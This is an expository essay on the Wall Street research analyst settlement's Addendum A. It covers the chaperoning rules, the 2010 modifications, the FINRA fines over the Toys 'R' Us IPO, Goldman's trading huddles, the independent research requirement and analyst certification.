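Before the pitch, a banker may ask the bank's medical devices analyst about the industry, the company or the merits of an offering. The banker must ask through a research manager or with a lawyer or compliance officer present, and the analyst must answer the same way, which is called chaperoning. The analyst may also start a chaperoned conversation about industry trends, provided it resembles what analysts tell investing customers. But neither may use these conversations to have the analyst identify possible deals, so a banker can ask whether a particular company is ready to go public but can't ask the analyst to name companies that are.

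Bankers pitch to companies without analysts. Addendum A barred analysts from pitches and from any other contact with a company to win its business. The regulators had alleged that bankers implicitly promised favourable research in meetings where the analyst was part of the sales team. When an analyst praises a company in front of its executives, they can infer that the published report will be favourable too.

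Most banks have a commitment committee, which reviews proposed offerings and decides whether the bank should take part. The committee may ask the analyst for an opinion, and the bankers working on the deal may attend the discussion, but the analyst must also have a chance to speak to the committee without them. This preserved a useful part of the old system, in which Merrill's internet analysts had vetoed some deals, because analysts can still take their doubts to people with the power to stop an offering. The clause cannot protect an analyst whose objections get back to the bankers afterwards, and if the committee rejects a deal after hearing from the analyst, the bankers will have little doubt about why.

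The analyst may talk to the company and do other research to help confirm that the offering documents disclose what they should. Under the 2003 terms, the analyst had to do this work separately from the bankers and could report findings to them only with a lawyer or compliance officer present. The company therefore had to answer many of the same questions twice.

**Setting the price.** Once the bank has been hired for a share offering, the analyst may advise its equity capital markets group, which structures and prices the sale, and pass on what investors have said about the deal. These conversations need no chaperone. This exception to the chaperoning rule is practical, because the analyst may know better than anyone else at the bank what investors will pay. But it also gives the analyst unsupervised contact with people whose work depends on completing the offering.

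Companies and their bankers market an offering to investors through a series of presentations called a road show. Analysts could not take part in the road show, and bankers could not direct them to promote the deal. Analysts could still explain the offering to the bank's sales force and to investors, as long as they did not appear alongside the company's managers or the deal's bankers. Anything they said about the offering's merits needed a reasonable basis. When they spoke to ten or more salespeople or investors at once, they also had to be "fair and balanced", a lawyer or compliance officer had to be present, and the bank had to keep a log.

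The settlement still let analysts help sell shares, but they had to do so separately from bankers. Supervision was closest at large meetings. A call to a single fund manager needed only a reasonable basis, although one large fund may buy more shares than many small investors combined.

### What the court changed in March 2010

The parties to the settlement expected the SEC to agree to change any term that new regulations had not replaced after five years, unless it thought the change contrary to the public interest. In August 2009 the banks told the court they "strongly believe[d]" that all of Addendum A's remaining operative terms should be removed. The SEC wanted to keep a number of them, so the banks asked for a narrower set of changes, which the SEC did not oppose. Judge Pauley approved all but one of these changes on 15 March 2010 (SEC, *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research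 Analyst Settlement*, 2010). The table draws on the GAO's comparison of the original and modified terms.

| Subject | Original terms | After March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Physically separate | No change |
| Bankers' questions about a company or deal | Chaperone required | No change |
| Talk about market and industry trends | Chaperone required | No change, because the judge refused the banks' request |
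| Analyst's private hearing before the commitment committee | Required | No change |
| Checks on offering documents | Analysts work apart from bankers | Analysts and bankers may attend the same sessions, with a chaperone |
| Analysts' advice on pricing | After the bank wins the job | Also when a listed company or its shareholder asks banks to bid for a share sale |
| Analysts' briefings to ten or more salespeople or investors | Fair and balanced, with a chaperone and a log | Fair and balanced |
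| Pitches and road shows | Addendum A bans analysts from both | Only the industry rules ban analysts from both |

The order also removed the settlement's own rules on reporting lines and pay, in most cases because industry rules by then offered comparable protection. The practical change was therefore smaller than the number of deleted clauses suggests. An analyst at a sanctioned bank still could not attend a pitch, because the self-regulators had banned this for every firm in 2003. They had added a ban on road shows in 2005.

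Allowing analysts and bankers to check offering documents in joint sessions meaningfully loosened the rules. The law firm Davis Polk told clients in *Modifications to Global Research Settlement Pave Way for Chaperoned Research* (2010) that these sessions would spare companies repeated meetings and could produce a better-informed discussion. Davis Polk advises on share offerings, so it would be expected to favor the change, but its point about duplication is fair. The drawback is that bankers can hear which questions worry the analyst.

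The seemingly minor change that the judge refused would have let analysts and bankers discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone, provided the analyst said only the sort of thing that customers might hear. The banks had offered to add training and controls. The court found the change "inconsistent with the Final Judgments and contrary to the public interest", according to the summary of its order in Justia's *S.E.C v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2010). The legal blog SEC Actions (2010) reports that the judge cited congressional testimony by William Donaldson, a former SEC chairman, that the jobs of bankers and analysts must not overlap.

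Newser's *SEC Loses Bid to Help Wall St. Drop Regulation* (2010) overstated the dispute. It reported that the SEC had tried to scrap the chaperone rule altogether, but the request came from the banks and covered only conversations about trends. Newser also quotes the judge's objection to "deconstructing the firewall". His caution makes sense even though the permitted subject was harmless, because a talk about trends in telecommunications can easily turn to the prospects of a particular client. A chaperone is there mainly to notice such a change, and without one the bank would have only the participants' word that it did not happen. The chaperone rule survived until the banks' motion of December 2025, to which the SEC consented in its *Notice Regarding Defendants' Rule 60(b) Motion to Modify Addendum A* (2025).

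### Toys "R" Us asks the analysts directly

Seven weeks after the judge's order, analysts from ten banks made the kind of presentation that the pitch ban was meant to prevent. Toys "R" Us had belonged since 2005 to a group of investors that included the private equity firms Bain Capital and KKR. In April 2010, the company and its owners invited the banks to compete for roles in a planned initial public offering. Seven of the ten, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, had signed the research settlement.

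The company asked each bank's analyst to present separately to its managers and owners on 5 May. FINRA found that the presentations were meant to ensure that the analysts' views, including on valuation, matched what the bankers were saying. Every bank understood that its analyst's performance would be a key factor in whether it got a role. Nine of the banks, all except Needham, also gave the company a valuation that combined the views of their analysts and bankers.

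A company has a strong reason to want this reassurance, because it chooses an underwriter partly on the price the bankers say they can get, and the bank's own analyst can undermine that price by later publishing a lower estimate. The law review article *Misbehaving Bankers* adds that 2010 was a slow year for public offerings, so banks were competing hard for the work.

The barrier inside the banks failed. *Misbehaving Bankers* quotes bankers urging analysts to keep their projections "tightly coordinated" with the underwriting pitch. Credit Suisse assured Toys "R" Us that it had approached the process "in complete alignment" after discussions among its bankers, equity capital markets group and analysts. Citigroup's bankers promised "firmwide support and advocacy for the Toys story and valuation". *Ten banks fined $43.5 million over Toys 'R' Us IPO conflicts* (Kell, 2014) reports that a Citigroup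 analyst wrote "I so want the bank to get this deal!" and that a Barclays analyst wondered afterwards whether his "fumble" had lost the bank the business. An analyst at Needham described "posturing" for the offering as "my whole life".

Even if no banker had spoken to an analyst, the company would still have heard the bankers' valuation in one meeting and asked for the analyst's in another. Each analyst would have known that a low figure could lose the bank the deal. Chaperoning conversations between analysts and bankers cannot remove this pressure, because it comes from the client.

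The problem would have remained even if every analyst had been honest. If ten analysts sincerely disagree about a company's value and the company favours the banks whose analysts like it most, the offering will end up with optimistic analysts even though none of them changed their opinion. Michaely and Womack had suggested this kind of selection as an innocent explanation for underwriters' favourable ratings, and the company's meetings made it part of the process of choosing banks.

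The rule that did apply was the ban on analysts helping to win banking business. By May 2010 this ban was no longer in Addendum A, but NASD Rule 2711 contained the same words and covered all ten banks. *Misbehaving Bankers* explains that the rule also barred analysts from communicating with a company while banks were competing for its business, except to gather information for due diligence. If the banks had obeyed, the company could have guessed at an analyst's opinion from published research on similar firms, but it couldn't have tested the analyst in person. However, a bank that refused the meeting on its own would probably have left the deal to its nine rivals.

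In December 2014, more than four and a half years after the meetings, FINRA fined all ten banks for using analysts to solicit business and for offering favourable research in return for a role.

| Fine | Banks |
|---|---|
| $5 million each | Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan |
| $4 million each | Deutsche Bank, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
| $2.5 million | Needham |
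| **$43.5 million** | **All ten** |

FINRA also found that six of the banks had inadequate procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges. The evidence that the company was testing the analysts is strong, but the evidence about promises is more mixed. FINRA counted implicit offers, such as voicing a positive outlook at the meetings, as well as explicit ones, and some analysts may have believed what they said. The published quotations show that analysts badly wanted the deal, whereas Henry Blodget's emails at Merrill showed that he privately despised stocks he was recommending. No investor lost money on the offering, because the company withdrew it in 2013.

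Some lawyers and advisers thought the boundary was unclear. Richard Truesdell, a partner at Davis Polk, said he advised companies planning an offering to "interview" the analysts. The heads of Solebury Capital, which advises companies on public offerings, described "informational" meetings with analysts as common, but said they covered only general market trends and that pitching was off limits. Confusion is a plausible defence for a bank that sends an analyst to a general discussion, but much less so for one that knew the company would use the meeting to choose its underwriters.

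The penalties may not have deterred banks much. The largest fine was less than a tenth of the $63 million that Salomon had earned from AT&T's wireless offering, although that deal was exceptionally large. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, had complained in May 2014 that FINRA's fines were too often "financially insignificant" to the firms that paid them. Citigroup had paid $15 million over a similar research complaint only weeks before the Toys "R" Us fines.

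### Goldman Sachs's trading huddles

Addendum A put a firewall between research and investment banking, but not between research and the bank's traders and salespeople. A bank could therefore profit from research through trading and sales without involving an investment banker.

In 2006 Goldman Sachs began holding weekly "trading huddles", at which analysts shared short-term ideas with the firm's traders and sometimes its salespeople. A year later it added the Asymmetric Service Initiative, under which analysts phoned selected clients with ideas from the huddles. The program covered about 180 clients, mostly hedge funds and investment managers, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims*. Goldman considered analysts' contributions to the huddles in their performance reviews, which could affect their pay.

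The conflict here was over who heard an analyst's opinion first. Analysts sometimes discussed a stock at a huddle while considering whether to change its published rating. FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures* describes a 2008 case in which an analyst told a huddle that companies exposed to consumers and small businesses were likely to come under pressure, and named one. The next day the analyst got approval to downgrade that company from neutral to sell and add it to Goldman's list of strongest sell recommendations, and Goldman published the change the same day. A trader or favoured client who acted on the remark would have traded before investors who were still relying on the neutral rating.

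The regulators argued that Goldman had created an obvious risk and then failed to monitor it. Goldman did not adequately review what analysts said in the huddles and failed to investigate some jumps in trading shortly before it added stocks to its list of strongest recommendations. The regulators did not establish that the analyst had deliberately given advance notice of the downgrade. In 2012 Goldman agreed to pay $11 million each to FINRA and the SEC, after a $10 million fine from Massachusetts the year before. It admitted some facts from the Massachusetts case but otherwise neither admitted nor denied the findings.

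Massachusetts had alleged that Goldman developed the huddles to raise more revenue to pay for research, according to the legal news site Mondaq. If so, the huddles were partly a response to the funding problem the settlement left unsolved, since giving the best trading clients early access to ideas was another way to earn money from research.

Goldman's 180 clients had much the same advantage that Merrill's 15 customers had allegedly enjoyed in 1966. The SEC (2012) applied the law written for leaks, charging Goldman with breaching its statutory duty to prevent misuse of inside information, in this case advance knowledge of its analysts' ratings.

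## The requirement to offer customers independent research

Even with analysts and bankers separated, banking still subsidised research. Some critics wanted to bar banks from covering companies they had banking deals with, but regulators rejected this as impractical. In 2003, Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* reported Columbia law professor John Coffee's view that there would be less research without a subsidy. Since regulators could not make a bank's own research fully independent, they required the bank to offer customers research from independent firms as well.

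The most obvious benefit was that a customer who saw two analysts disagree might think again before buying. The Los Angeles Times' *Can Outside Research Clean Up the Street?* reported in November 2002 that Coffee also hoped for what he called an "embarrassment cost". A Merrill broker might recommend a stock more modestly if the customer could see that others thought less of it. This would work even if few customers read the outside research, as long as brokers and analysts worried about those who did.

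Under the plan being negotiated that autumn, the banks would have paid $1 billion over five years, and a single panel would have picked the most accurate research firms in each industry. Scott Cleland, who ran the independent firm Precursor, doubted that a "quasi-government body" would be good at "picking stock pickers". He said his firm would not compete for the contracts because the money was temporary and tainted. The final settlement provided $432.5 million and replaced the panel with a separate consultant for each bank.

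### What customers received

Part III of Addendum A set out the requirement. Under the SEC's text for a bank that joined in 2004, each bank had to have contracts with at least three unaffiliated research providers at any given time during a five-year period. The providers supplied research on US-listed stocks that the bank's own analysts covered. The minimum applied to the bank as a whole, so a customer might find only one outside opinion on a particular company, or none if no provider covered it. A bank could also meet the minimum through a single contract with a consolidator that gave access to three or more providers.

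| When | What the bank had to give the customer |
|---|---|
| A broker recommends a trade | Notice that independent research on the company is available free |
| The bank confirms the trade | The bank's rating and the independent ratings |
| The bank sends a regular account statement | Both sets of ratings for each covered stock the customer owns |
| The bank distributes its own research | Independent reports, by the same means |

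The order of these steps was a weakness. The broker had to tell the customer that another opinion existed but did not have to say what it was. The ratings arrived with the trade confirmation, so someone who agreed on the phone to buy a stock might learn only afterwards that an outside analyst rated it a sell. The account statement came at a more useful time for customers deciding whether to keep a stock they owned.

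Many customers would also ask their broker whether to believe the bank's opinion or the outsider's, which left the choice to an employee of the bank. In the Los Angeles Times article *Brokers Set to Pass Along Advice From Outsiders*, securities lawyer Steven Caruso said such questions put the broker "in a tough spot".

The requirement was mainly for individuals. Institutions with at least $10 million in securities got the notices only if they asked, and institutions with between $1 million and $10 million could choose a yearly notice instead of one for each trade. If a bank stopped covering a company, the bank's consultant had to try to keep supplying independent research on that company for at least 18 months, unless the five-year period ended first.

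Independent research could include a survey of ratings from many firms, including banks. But if a bank showed only one outside rating for a company, it could not be a consensus rating. This was sensible, because an average made up largely of banks' ratings could reproduce the optimism that the outside opinion was supposed to offset.

### Why the bank did not choose

A bank that picked its own outside analysts could hire the ones most likely to agree with it. Even if it chose fairly, the analysts would know that the bank decided whether to renew their contracts. Coffee warned that a research firm that criticised a stock the bank was selling might lose its next contract. Documents released with the settlement showed that some banks had already paid outside analysts for research intended to support the banks' underwriting while appearing objective. Coffee argued that outside analysts could charge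 high fees for biased research because they looked independent.

Part III therefore gave the final decision to an independent consultant, who had to consult the bank but did not need its agreement. The consultant had to be acceptable to the bank, the SEC, NASD, the NYSE, New York's attorney general and the state regulators' association, and the regulators also had to approve the fee arrangement. The consultant could not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards. The second restriction made it harder for a bank to reward a helpful consultant with a later job.

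The consultant also chose which independent ratings appeared on confirmations and statements. If a bank had made this choice itself, it could have bought a wide range of research and displayed the ratings closest to its own.

In choosing providers, the consultant had to consider their conflicts of interest, their past accuracy, their cost, how much the bank's customers used their research, and whether they had enough other clients to be independent of the bank. The last criterion directly addressed Coffee's worry about renewals, although it favoured large, established firms over small ones that might have had more original opinions.

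The banks could not save money by keeping the programme small. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* required Merrill to provide $75 million for independent research over the five years. Any money left over would go in equal shares to NASD and the NYSE for regulation and enforcement. Merrill did not have to spend more than the $75 million, however popular the research became.

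The consultant only had authority to choose the research. The bank ran the website where customers found it and employed the brokers who told them about it. The bank had to deliver independent reports in the same way as its own, but it did not have to encourage customers to read them. According to Time (2009), the banks never made much effort to advertise the research or explain its value.

### How much customers used it

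The requirement took effect on 27 July 2004, according to Compliance Week's *Impact of Independent Research Settlement Unclear*. The banks' consultants spent the preceding months interviewing research firms. UBS's consultant, Michael Dritz, met more than 70, and Merrill's, Bridget Macaskill, met at least 50. At least four of the ten banks used BNY Jaywalk, a consolidator that employed no analysts but had contracts with more than 100 research firms covering about 6,000 stocks. Dritz expected to need about 25 of those firms to match UBS's coverage of 950 stocks. Citigroup's consultant signed five well-known firms directly, including Morningstar and Standard & Poor's.

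Much of this research had been written for professional investors, so Macaskill asked firms to shorten and simplify it. She said individuals would get the same ratings and, she hoped, the same quality of thinking. Chuck Hill, a consultant who tracked analysts' recommendations, expected the best firms to leave before long and work for institutions, "where the money is".

The available usage figures come from the consultants' first reports, which covered spending up to mid-2005. By then the ten banks had spent nearly $74 million, according to a news account of the reports quoted in *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a November 2005 post on the blog Crossing Wall Street.

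| Bank | Spent by mid-2005 | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | $13 million | Little feedback from investors, but the consultant thought use was "extensive" |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | Nearly $10 million | About 10,000 website hits, mostly from brokers; 110 retail customers in the first year |
| Goldman Sachs | $8 million | 408 visitors in July 2004; a monthly high of about 722 in 2005 |
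| Lehman Brothers | Not given | Less than 1% of hits on the bank's website |

Credit Suisse First Boston spent about $90,000 for each retail customer who visited its site. That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because the bank had few retail customers and its brokers also used the research. But Lehman's consultant also wrote that individual investors, for whom the programme was intended, were using the research less than expected.

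Website visits also leave out customers who saw the ratings on paper. Account statements showed any independent ratings the consultant had selected for each covered stock, so far more people probably saw the ratings than opened a report. No comparable figures appear to be public for later years or for the programme as a whole, and nobody seems to have measured how often an independent rating changed a customer's decision. Michael Mayhew, whose firm Integrity Research Associates evaluates research providers, told Time that investment professionals read the reports and passed on what they learned to clients. If so, the research reached individuals, but often through the brokers it was partly meant to check.

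Choosing the research was also expensive. By 2005 UBS's consultant had earned $1.6 million for about 3,700 hours of work over two years. Merrill had set aside $1.25 million for its consultant's fees and costs, and she had already earned nearly $1 million.

### Whether independent analysts gave better advice

Marshall Blume, a finance professor at Wharton, expected the money to benefit only the firms that received it. He told Knowledge at Wharton that investors with access to readily available research did not earn unusually high returns. But research could still be useful if it kept customers from following worse advice from their own bank.

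Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, examined recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a stock's return that general market movements and similar factors do not explain. Abnormal returns on stocks that independent firms rated buy were higher than on stocks that investment banks rated buy by an average of 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 points a year.

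The banks' negative advice was better, however. Stocks they rated hold or sell did worse than those with the same ratings from independent firms, by 4.5 percentage points a year, according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*. The banks' buy ratings underperformed mostly after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000.

This pattern fits reluctance to downgrade better than lack of skill. If the banks' analysts had simply been worse at judging companies, their hold and sell ratings should have been worse too. Delays in downgrading, such as Jack Grubman's with telecommunications stocks in 2001, would produce such a gap. A bank that rarely criticised companies may also have had unusually strong reasons when it did, which would explain why its negative ratings were informative.

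Investors in those years would have done well to use research from both groups, giving more weight to the independents on what to buy and to the banks on what to avoid. The study therefore supports showing customers both opinions more than replacing the bank's research with independent research.

The study does not show that the settlement's programme worked, because its data end a year before customers received any of the research. The independent firms in the study may also have differed from the ones the consultants hired. They were defined as securities firms with no investment banking business, which could include firms that depended on trading commissions.

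There is less evidence on whether competition from independents changed the banks' own research. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, report that a 2006 version of *Independents' day?* (Clarke, Khorana and colleagues, 2011) found that the settlement had no effect on the relative bias of analysts' forecasts. This is weak evidence against Coffee's embarrassment argument, because the 2006 version could cover at most about two years of the programme, and an embarrassed analyst might change a buy rating, which customers saw on their statements, without changing an earnings forecast.

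### The money stops

The requirement expired in July 2009 for the original ten banks and later for the two that joined in 2004, whose five-year terms started later. Unlike the rules on separation, Part III had an end date and a fixed budget from the start. To extend it, the regulators would have had to impose a new obligation and find new money. They do not appear to have explained publicly why they did not try, and the low usage figures would have made an extension hard to justify.

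By 2009 an estimated 60 to 70 firms were selling research through the programme, which brought them nearly $90 million a year between them. The largest were Standard & Poor's, Morningstar and Argus, which had plenty of other business. Many of the smaller firms had come to depend on the settlement. Time described how several planned to replace the income:

- Thomas White International, which had formed a consortium with four other firms to win settlement contracts, went back to managing money for institutions.
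- Ross Smith Energy Group, which followed oil and gas companies, was moving into investment banking.
- Rapid Ratings was selling analysis to companies that wanted to check the finances of their business partners.
- Argus and two other firms joined the London Stock Exchange in a scheme to cover smaller companies that were willing to pay for it.

None of these plans involved giving advice to individual investors. In 2003 Andrew Metrick, a finance professor, saw little evidence that investors would pay enough to support many independent firms once the settlement's money ran out, and he seems to have been right. In 2012, spending on independent research was on course to be 24% lower than in 2008, according to a Reuters report summarised in Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades*. Eliot Spitzer, who had led the New York investigation, said "People want the content, they don't want to pay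 for it," and compared the industry to news organisations competing with free articles online.

The end of the programme explains only part of the decline. Many independent firms relied on commission-sharing agreements, under which an institution trades through one broker, which passes part of the commission to a research firm. These agreements had helped well-known analysts such as Meredith Whitney leave large firms and start their own. IR Impact's *The fragmentation of equity research* describes how the financial crisis shrank the commission budgets that paid for these agreements.

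### Independent firms' own conflicts

John Eade, the president of Argus, said in 2002 that it was "hard to be totally conflict-free" and noted that his own firm also managed money. Part III was strictest about investment banking, the conflict behind the scandal, and barred providers from doing any. It barred them from brokerage only where they competed directly and significantly with the bank, and left other conflicts to the consultant's judgement.

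Brokerage can distort research at least as much as banking does. A Harvard study quoted in the blog post *Brokerage firms' research is more optimistic than that of the major investment banks* found that analysts at firms with no underwriting business were more optimistic than those at firms with both underwriting and trading. The researchers attributed this to the use of trading revenue to fund research. A provider that depended on commissions could therefore meet the ban on investment banking and still publish more optimistic research than the bank whose research it was supposed to balance.

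Subscriptions give analysts a better reason to be accurate, since the people who rely on the advice pay for it. But subscribers may want something different from what an ordinary customer needs. Some independent firms did well in the falling market of the early 2000s because hedge funds wanted to know which stocks to bet against, and a firm with such clients has a reason to look for bad news. Subscribers also pay partly for ideas that other investors don't have, so it is hard for a firm to serve them while also providing the same research free to every customer of a large bank.

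The most direct conflict arises when the company being rated pays for the research. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) lists such research among the businesses that grew after the settlement. This research can be useful to small companies that no one else would cover, and a fee fixed in advance gives the analyst less reason to flatter the company than one that depends on the rating. But the company can still decline to renew the contract, which creates the same pressure Coffee described between research firms and banks.

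Because of these conflicts, outside research was not necessarily unbiased, but even a biased second opinion can be useful. A firm that sells subscriptions to hedge funds doesn't share a bank's incentive to please companies whose shares the bank wants to underwrite, so a customer can learn something when the two disagree. The danger is greater when both opinions are biased in the same direction. If a bank and an outside broker both earn more when customers buy, two buy ratings on a statement look like confirmation even though the same incentive may have produced both. Under Part III, consultants had to consider each provider's conflicts, but except in investment banking, they did not have to choose providers whose conflicts differed from the bank's.

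## Disclosure, internal review and outside monitors

Customers could compare a bank's own report with independent research. Addendum A also required each bank to print a warning on the report's first page, keep a public record of past ratings, and have a committee review changes before customers saw them. Each bank then had to hire an outside monitor to test whether its safeguards worked. Separately, the SEC began requiring analysts at every broker to certify that they believed what they published.

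### The warning and the public record

Every research report had to carry a notice on its first page, in type at least as large as the report's own text. The bank had to state that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in its research reports" and might therefore have a conflict of interest. It also had to advise investors to treat the report as only one factor in their decision.

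The notice had the same wording on every report, so it gave readers no reason to trust one of the bank's reports less than another. They could not tell from it whether the bank was about to earn $63 million from the company or had never dealt with it. Industry rules required more specific facts. Under NASD Rule 2711, a report with a rating had to give the percentages of the bank's ratings that were buy, hold and sell, and the percentage of companies in each group that had been banking clients in the past year. These figures showed readers whether clients were more common among the buys than among the sells.

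According to the GAO, the self-regulators' staff worried in 2005 that the volume of disclosures was obscuring their message. They proposed putting a prominent warning on the report's cover and the details on the bank's website. FINRA later dropped the idea because the SEC read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as requiring the details in the report itself. Some brokers told the GAO that the disclosures had become too long and complex to be useful, while investors' associations said they still did not convey how large a conflict was.

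The public record was potentially more useful, because people could compare an analyst's forecasts with later share prices and earnings instead of guessing how much to discount the analyst's views. Within 90 days of the end of each quarter, a bank had to post a downloadable list of the ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts in its reports, with the names of the analysts responsible. The court removed this requirement in March 2010. The industry rules offered a partial substitute, a chart in each report of the company's share price over the period the bank had rated it. But each chart covered only one company, so a customer would have had to collect many reports to judge an analyst's whole record.

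### Certifying a belief

Regulation AC took effect in April 2003 and applies to the analyst mainly responsible for a report. The analyst must certify that the report reflects their own views and state whether any part of their pay is related to the specific recommendation. If so, the report must give the source, amount and purpose of the payment and warn that it may influence the recommendation. A bonus linked to the whole firm's revenue, which Addendum A permitted, would not normally count as pay for a specific recommendation.

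A broker breaks the rule if it distributes a report without the analyst's certification, so an analyst who refuses to sign can block publication. The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003) explains that the certification covers the analysis as well as the rating, and that a rating that contradicts the analysis could make the certification false. Analysts who speak in public must certify their remarks every quarter. If an analyst does not, the broker must notify its regulator and disclose the missing certification in that analyst's reports for 120 days.

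If a quantitative model produces a report and no analyst is identified, the SEC lets the firm certify that the report accurately reflects its model. But if an analyst's pay depends on how the model performs, the SEC treats the model's design as an expression of that analyst's views, and the analyst must certify the report.

Certification made it a violation in itself for an analyst to publish one opinion while holding another, as Henry Blodget appeared to do at Merrill. Proving what an analyst believed is difficult. ThinkAdvisor's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Kept Some Doubts to Himself* (2016) compares equity research to the priesthood, as one of the few careers in which private doubt is disqualifying, and asks how the SEC can know what anyone thinks.

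In the case that prompted the column, the SEC knew the analyst's private view because he had shared it with colleagues. Charles Grom of Deutsche Bank certified a March 2012 report that rated the retailer Big Lots a buy. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Issued Stock Rating Inconsistent With Personal View* (2016), he had privately indicated to research and sales staff that he had not downgraded the company because he wanted to keep his relationship with its managers. He paid $100,000 and accepted a one-year suspension without admitting or denying the findings. An SEC spokesman told Compliance Week that this was the first Regulation AC case against an individual, almost 13 years after the rule took effect. The SEC had brought at least one case against a firm, in 2008.

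Certification covers pressure from a company's executives as well as from bankers, because it applies whatever the reason for the dishonesty. But it does not catch analysts who have convinced themselves of a favourable opinion, and a careful analyst can avoid putting doubts in writing. Regulators also depend on brokers to keep analysts' messages. In October 2016 Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $9.5 million, mainly for failing to protect unpublished research, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Failed to Properly Safeguard Research Information* (2016). The bank had also failed to properly preserve and provide some electronic records that the SEC wanted for its investigation.

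### The review committee

A committee can question a weak argument without having to prove that the analyst is insincere. Addendum A required each bank to set up a committee of research managers, to which it could add other staff but no bankers. The committee had three duties:

- reviewing every change of rating and every "material" change in a price target, before publication where practicable
- periodically checking published reports to see whether a rating or target ought to change
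- monitoring the overall quality and accuracy of the bank's research

The periodic checks most directly addressed the problem that had caused the scandal. Merrill kept InfoSpace at its highest rating while the shares fell by 90%, so a committee that looked only at proposed rating changes would not have reviewed that rating. The court kept the committee requirement in 2010, when the industry rules had no equivalent.

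Banks differed in how seriously they took internal review. Piorkowski (2024), in *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production*, quotes a case study of Morgan Stanley in which the review committee often sent reports back and analysts complained, but the research improved. He also quotes an account of a "check the box mentality" among both analysts and committees at some banks.

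### What analysts did at a 10% line

Addendum A did not define a "material" change in a price target, so each bank had to decide which changes needed review. UBS's published policy requires its committee to approve changes of 10% or more. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but analysts can avoid review by keeping each change under 10%.

Suppose a UBS analyst has a $100 target for a stock and now thinks it should be $118. Raising it all at once is an 18% change, which needs the committee's approval. The analyst could instead raise it to $109, a 9% change, and later to $118, an 8.3% change, without approval for either step. Two steps of just under 10% each can cover any increase of less than 21%. Between the two changes, customers see a $109 target that the analyst already considers too low, which is hard to reconcile with certifying that the report reflects his or her views.

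Piorkowski tested whether analysts behaved this way, using price targets from 2000–2002 and 2004–2006. He had usable data for nine of the twelve sanctioned banks. He excluded target changes that accompanied a new rating, because those needed review whatever their size. This left 93,911 changes for the first test.

That test checks for a break at 10% in the distribution of changes by size, ignoring whether they are increases or cuts. It estimates how common changes are just below 10% and just above it. Without a rule at 10%, the two estimates should be similar, apart from analysts' tendency to choose round numbers. If analysts are avoiding review, changes should cluster just below 10% and be scarce just above it. The test divides the gap between the estimates by its margin of error. In the table, a large negative number means a sharp drop at 10%.

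| Bank and period | Test statistic at 10% |
|---|---|
| UBS, 2000–2002 | +1.58 |
| UBS, 2004–2006 | −12.32 |
| Other eight banks together, 2004–2006 | +3.69 |
| Lehman Brothers, 2004–2006 | −9.29 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2004–2006 | −0.13 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2004–2006, without changes of exactly 10% | −5.69 |

After the settlement, changes just above 10% were less than half as common at UBS as changes just below 10%. There was no such drop before the settlement. This is strong evidence that UBS already had the 10% threshold in 2004–2006, although the policy document Piorkowski cites dates from 2021.

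Piorkowski searched the other banks' data for the same pattern and found it at Lehman. Morgan Stanley's data show a drop only when changes of exactly 10% are excluded. He reasoned that a bank might review changes of *more* than 10%, so analysts would favour a change of exactly 10% to avoid review. Excluding those changes can itself create an apparent drop, so he required a test result below −3.09, which chance would produce about once in a thousand tests. Merrill's result of −2.64 missed this cutoff but would pass a more usual one. The evidence for a review threshold is therefore weaker at Morgan Stanley than at Lehman.

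The number of target changes shifted as the two-step example would predict. Piorkowski compared UBS analysts with those at the other banks before and after the settlement, controlling for differences between analysts and for events at each company in each year. Relative to the others, UBS analysts made 23% fewer changes above 10%, 76% more below it, and 31% more in total. The comparison group included Lehman and Morgan Stanley, so if those banks had the same threshold, the true effect was probably larger. UBS analysts had already begun to change targets relatively more often in 2001, but this would not explain why the extra changes fell just short of 10%. A former senior analyst also told Piorkowski of sometimes reconsidering a change to keep it under the threshold, because meeting the committee would cause delay.

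### Slower reports, no less optimistic

To measure the delay, Piorkowski studied 13,900 cases in which an analyst issued a new earnings forecast and price target together after a company announced its results. He compared the waits for changes above and below 10%, before and after the settlement, at the three banks with an apparent line and the six without one. The wait for above-10% changes at the three banks grew by about 40% relative to the other groups. That would add about three days to the average wait of eight trading days, but half of all the reports appeared within one day, so the typical delay was much shorter.

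The delay was concentrated in reports that followed small earnings surprises, which suggests that committees moved faster when clients most wanted the research. It was also concentrated among analysts who had been at their bank longest. The evidence for a delay is weaker than the evidence for avoidance, because 2005 is the only individual year with a clear effect. The delay may also have arisen because the changes sent to review were less urgent, since analysts in a hurry had the most reason to stay under 10% and avoid review.

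There is little evidence that review improved reports enough to justify the delay. Piorkowski measured optimism by how far a price target exceeded the share price six months later. The average gap was 23% of the share price at the time of the report. Targets became less optimistic after the settlement at both groups of banks, but reviewed targets did not improve more than unreviewed ones. Their accuracy did not differ either. The only sign of a benefit was in the earnings forecasts published with reviewed targets, which became somewhat less optimistic, a result Piorkowski calls weak.

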